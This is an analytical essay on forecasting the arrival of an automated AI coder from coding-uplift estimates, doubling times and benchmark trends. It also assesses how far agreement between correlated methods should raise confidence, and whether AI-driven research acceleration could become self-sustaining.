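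The simplest version of the forecast has three parameters, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect. The time to the automated coder is

T = τ × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is coding uplift today, U* is coding uplift when the automated coder arrives, and τ is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x, 20x and five months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

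| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at the automated coder | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 21 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 15 |
| 2x | 7 months | 20x | 4.2 | 30 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays the automated coder by less than four months, whereas plausible horizon requirements can differ by years of progress. Present uplift matters more. Starting from 1.2x, close to the higher of METR's two trial results, delays the automated coder by a year.

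The doubling time is hard to measure because it depends on small values of uplift minus 1. When uplift rises from 1.25x to 4x, uplift minus 1 rises from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. If the first survey had found 1.1x, the same calculation would give 4.9 doublings, and if it had found 1.5x, only 2.6. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time from two months to 3.5 because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

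METR's survey gives a slower rate. Its respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which implies that the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. Their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. At that rate, going from 2x to 20x would take over seven years.

Benchmarks can provide another estimate of the rate. In the worked example, doubling the time horizon from 8 to 16 hours raises the automated share from 50% to 60%, before any correction for real work. Under Amdahl's law, uplift minus 1 rises from 1 to about 1.5, which is 0.6 of a doubling. If the horizon doubles every four months, uplift minus 1 doubles every six or seven months. Correcting for real work by starting from a horizon six times shorter gives almost the same rate, so the correction affects the rate less than it affects the level of uplift.

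Kwa's model also leads to exponential growth. If f is the automated share on his curve and uplift is 1 / (1 − f), then

U − 1 = (E / E½)^v

so uplift minus 1 grows exponentially whenever effective compute E does. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, for a total of 13-fold. With his range for v, uplift minus 1 would double every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is therefore at the fast end, although coding should be easier to automate than the whole range of research tasks that Kwa considers.

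A reader of the AI Futures Project's post made the more basic objection that a large speedup for human coders doesn't show that AI could work without them. Under Amdahl's law, a 20x uplift requires automating only 95% of the work, and if the other 5% is indispensable, the AI alone produces nothing. The full model partly addresses this by including a separate capability level at which AI can do every kind of coding task, and by letting its automation curve pass 100%. The forecasters estimate that level from present uplift, its growth rate, and an assumption about how difficult the remaining tasks are. The simple formula leaves all this out, so its 20x is only a rough substitute for the milestone.

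### How much the agreement between methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, because he had guessed the parameters without calculating what they implied. This agreement should add less confidence the more closely the methods' errors are correlated.

Averaging three equally uncertain estimates would reduce the standard error by 42% if they were independent, but by only 11% if their errors had a correlation of 0.7. The true correlation is unknown but probably high, since the three methods share authors and assumptions. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters, and both the revenue method and the correction to uplift's doubling time rely on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

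Correlated methods can also agree on a wrong date. If growth in compute slows sharply in 2027, all three dates will be too early, and their agreement in 2026 will not have helped anyone foresee it. Agreement is more useful for catching mistakes in a single method. A programming error in the time-horizon calculation, like the one titotal exposed, would probably have made that method's date differ from the other two.

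The evidence would be better if the people choosing parameters for one method had not seen the other two. Otherwise, a modeler can count the three methods as little more than one estimate and keep the interval almost as wide as before.

### Whether the speedup could sustain itself

Takeoff models also need to know whether AI's contribution to research is large enough to keep progress accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight coauthors define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibrated model, it requires

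r × e × c > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.72.

Cunningham and his coauthors set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relation between training compute and the index. The condition then holds if e is above 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, so a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

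To estimate the actual value, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, each point added about 9%. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only labor, while total research effort includes compute. With a labor exponent of 0.3, a fourfold gain in labor raises total research effort by less than 3% per point.

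This suggests that AI's contribution is not yet self-sustaining, but the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and his coauthors cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from the staff survey. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If changes like this mean research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%. Two of the coauthors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

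The contribution per point is also rising. With Kokotajlo's parameters and an index that grows 15 points a year, each point now adds about 6% to coding uplift and would add about 11% when uplift reaches 20x. Even if all of that carried over to research effort, it would be below the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress, so an automated coder could arrive first. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, however, each point would add about 15% by then. Which comes first therefore depends on the doubling time, which nobody has measured well.

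Progress can speed up without meeting this condition. A company whose researchers produce more will improve its models sooner, and a takeoff model should include that gain even if the acceleration would fade without more people and chips. The calibration also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more compute.

### Combining the evidence and reporting a range

A modeler can combine the benchmark estimate with the direct evidence in five steps.

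1. Choose one quantity, such as coding uplift in August 2026 compared with no AI, and state whether it means speed or value.
2. Calculate it from benchmark scores and write down the range before looking at the trials and surveys. Otherwise, it is too easy to adjust the corrections until the answer fits.
3. Convert the direct evidence to the same quantity and date. Treat METR's trial as a probable lower bound and the staff surveys as probable upper bounds, because averaging a number that is too low with one that is too high gives a sensible result only by luck.
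4. If the ranges don't overlap, find the step that explains the difference. If they do, choose a central value and keep the range wide enough to cover the errors that the sources share.
5. Carry the whole range through the later steps, and report the result with the assumptions behind it.

The table applies the last step to a range of 1.2x to 4x for coding uplift, with Kokotajlo's 2x in the middle. It assumes coding is half of research labor. Across the three columns, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 0, 0.5 and 1, and the labor exponent is 0.12, 0.3 and 0.55.

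| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 1.2x | 2x | 4x |
| Output of research labor | 1.09x | 1.37x | 2x |
| Research uplift | 1.01x | 1.10x | 1.46x |
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 7 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Time to a coding uplift of 20x | 46 months | 21 months | 9 months |

The outer columns are more extreme than an 80% interval because they assume every input is wrong in the same direction. If there were a 10% chance that present uplift is as low as in the low column, and an independent 10% chance that its doubling time is as long, both would be true only 1% of the time. A simulation that draws the inputs at random, and correlates those affected by the same bias, gives a more reasonable interval. The modeler should report the research uplift and the milestone date separately, since the evidence for the uplift is much better.

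It also helps to publish a prediction that the next measurement could prove wrong. With Kokotajlo's parameters, coding uplift should reach about 3.6x by March 2027, while METR's respondents expected the value of their work to be 2.5 times as high by then. Coding uplift and value of work are different quantities, so a modeler should compare their growth rather than their levels. METR hopes to survey the same people again.
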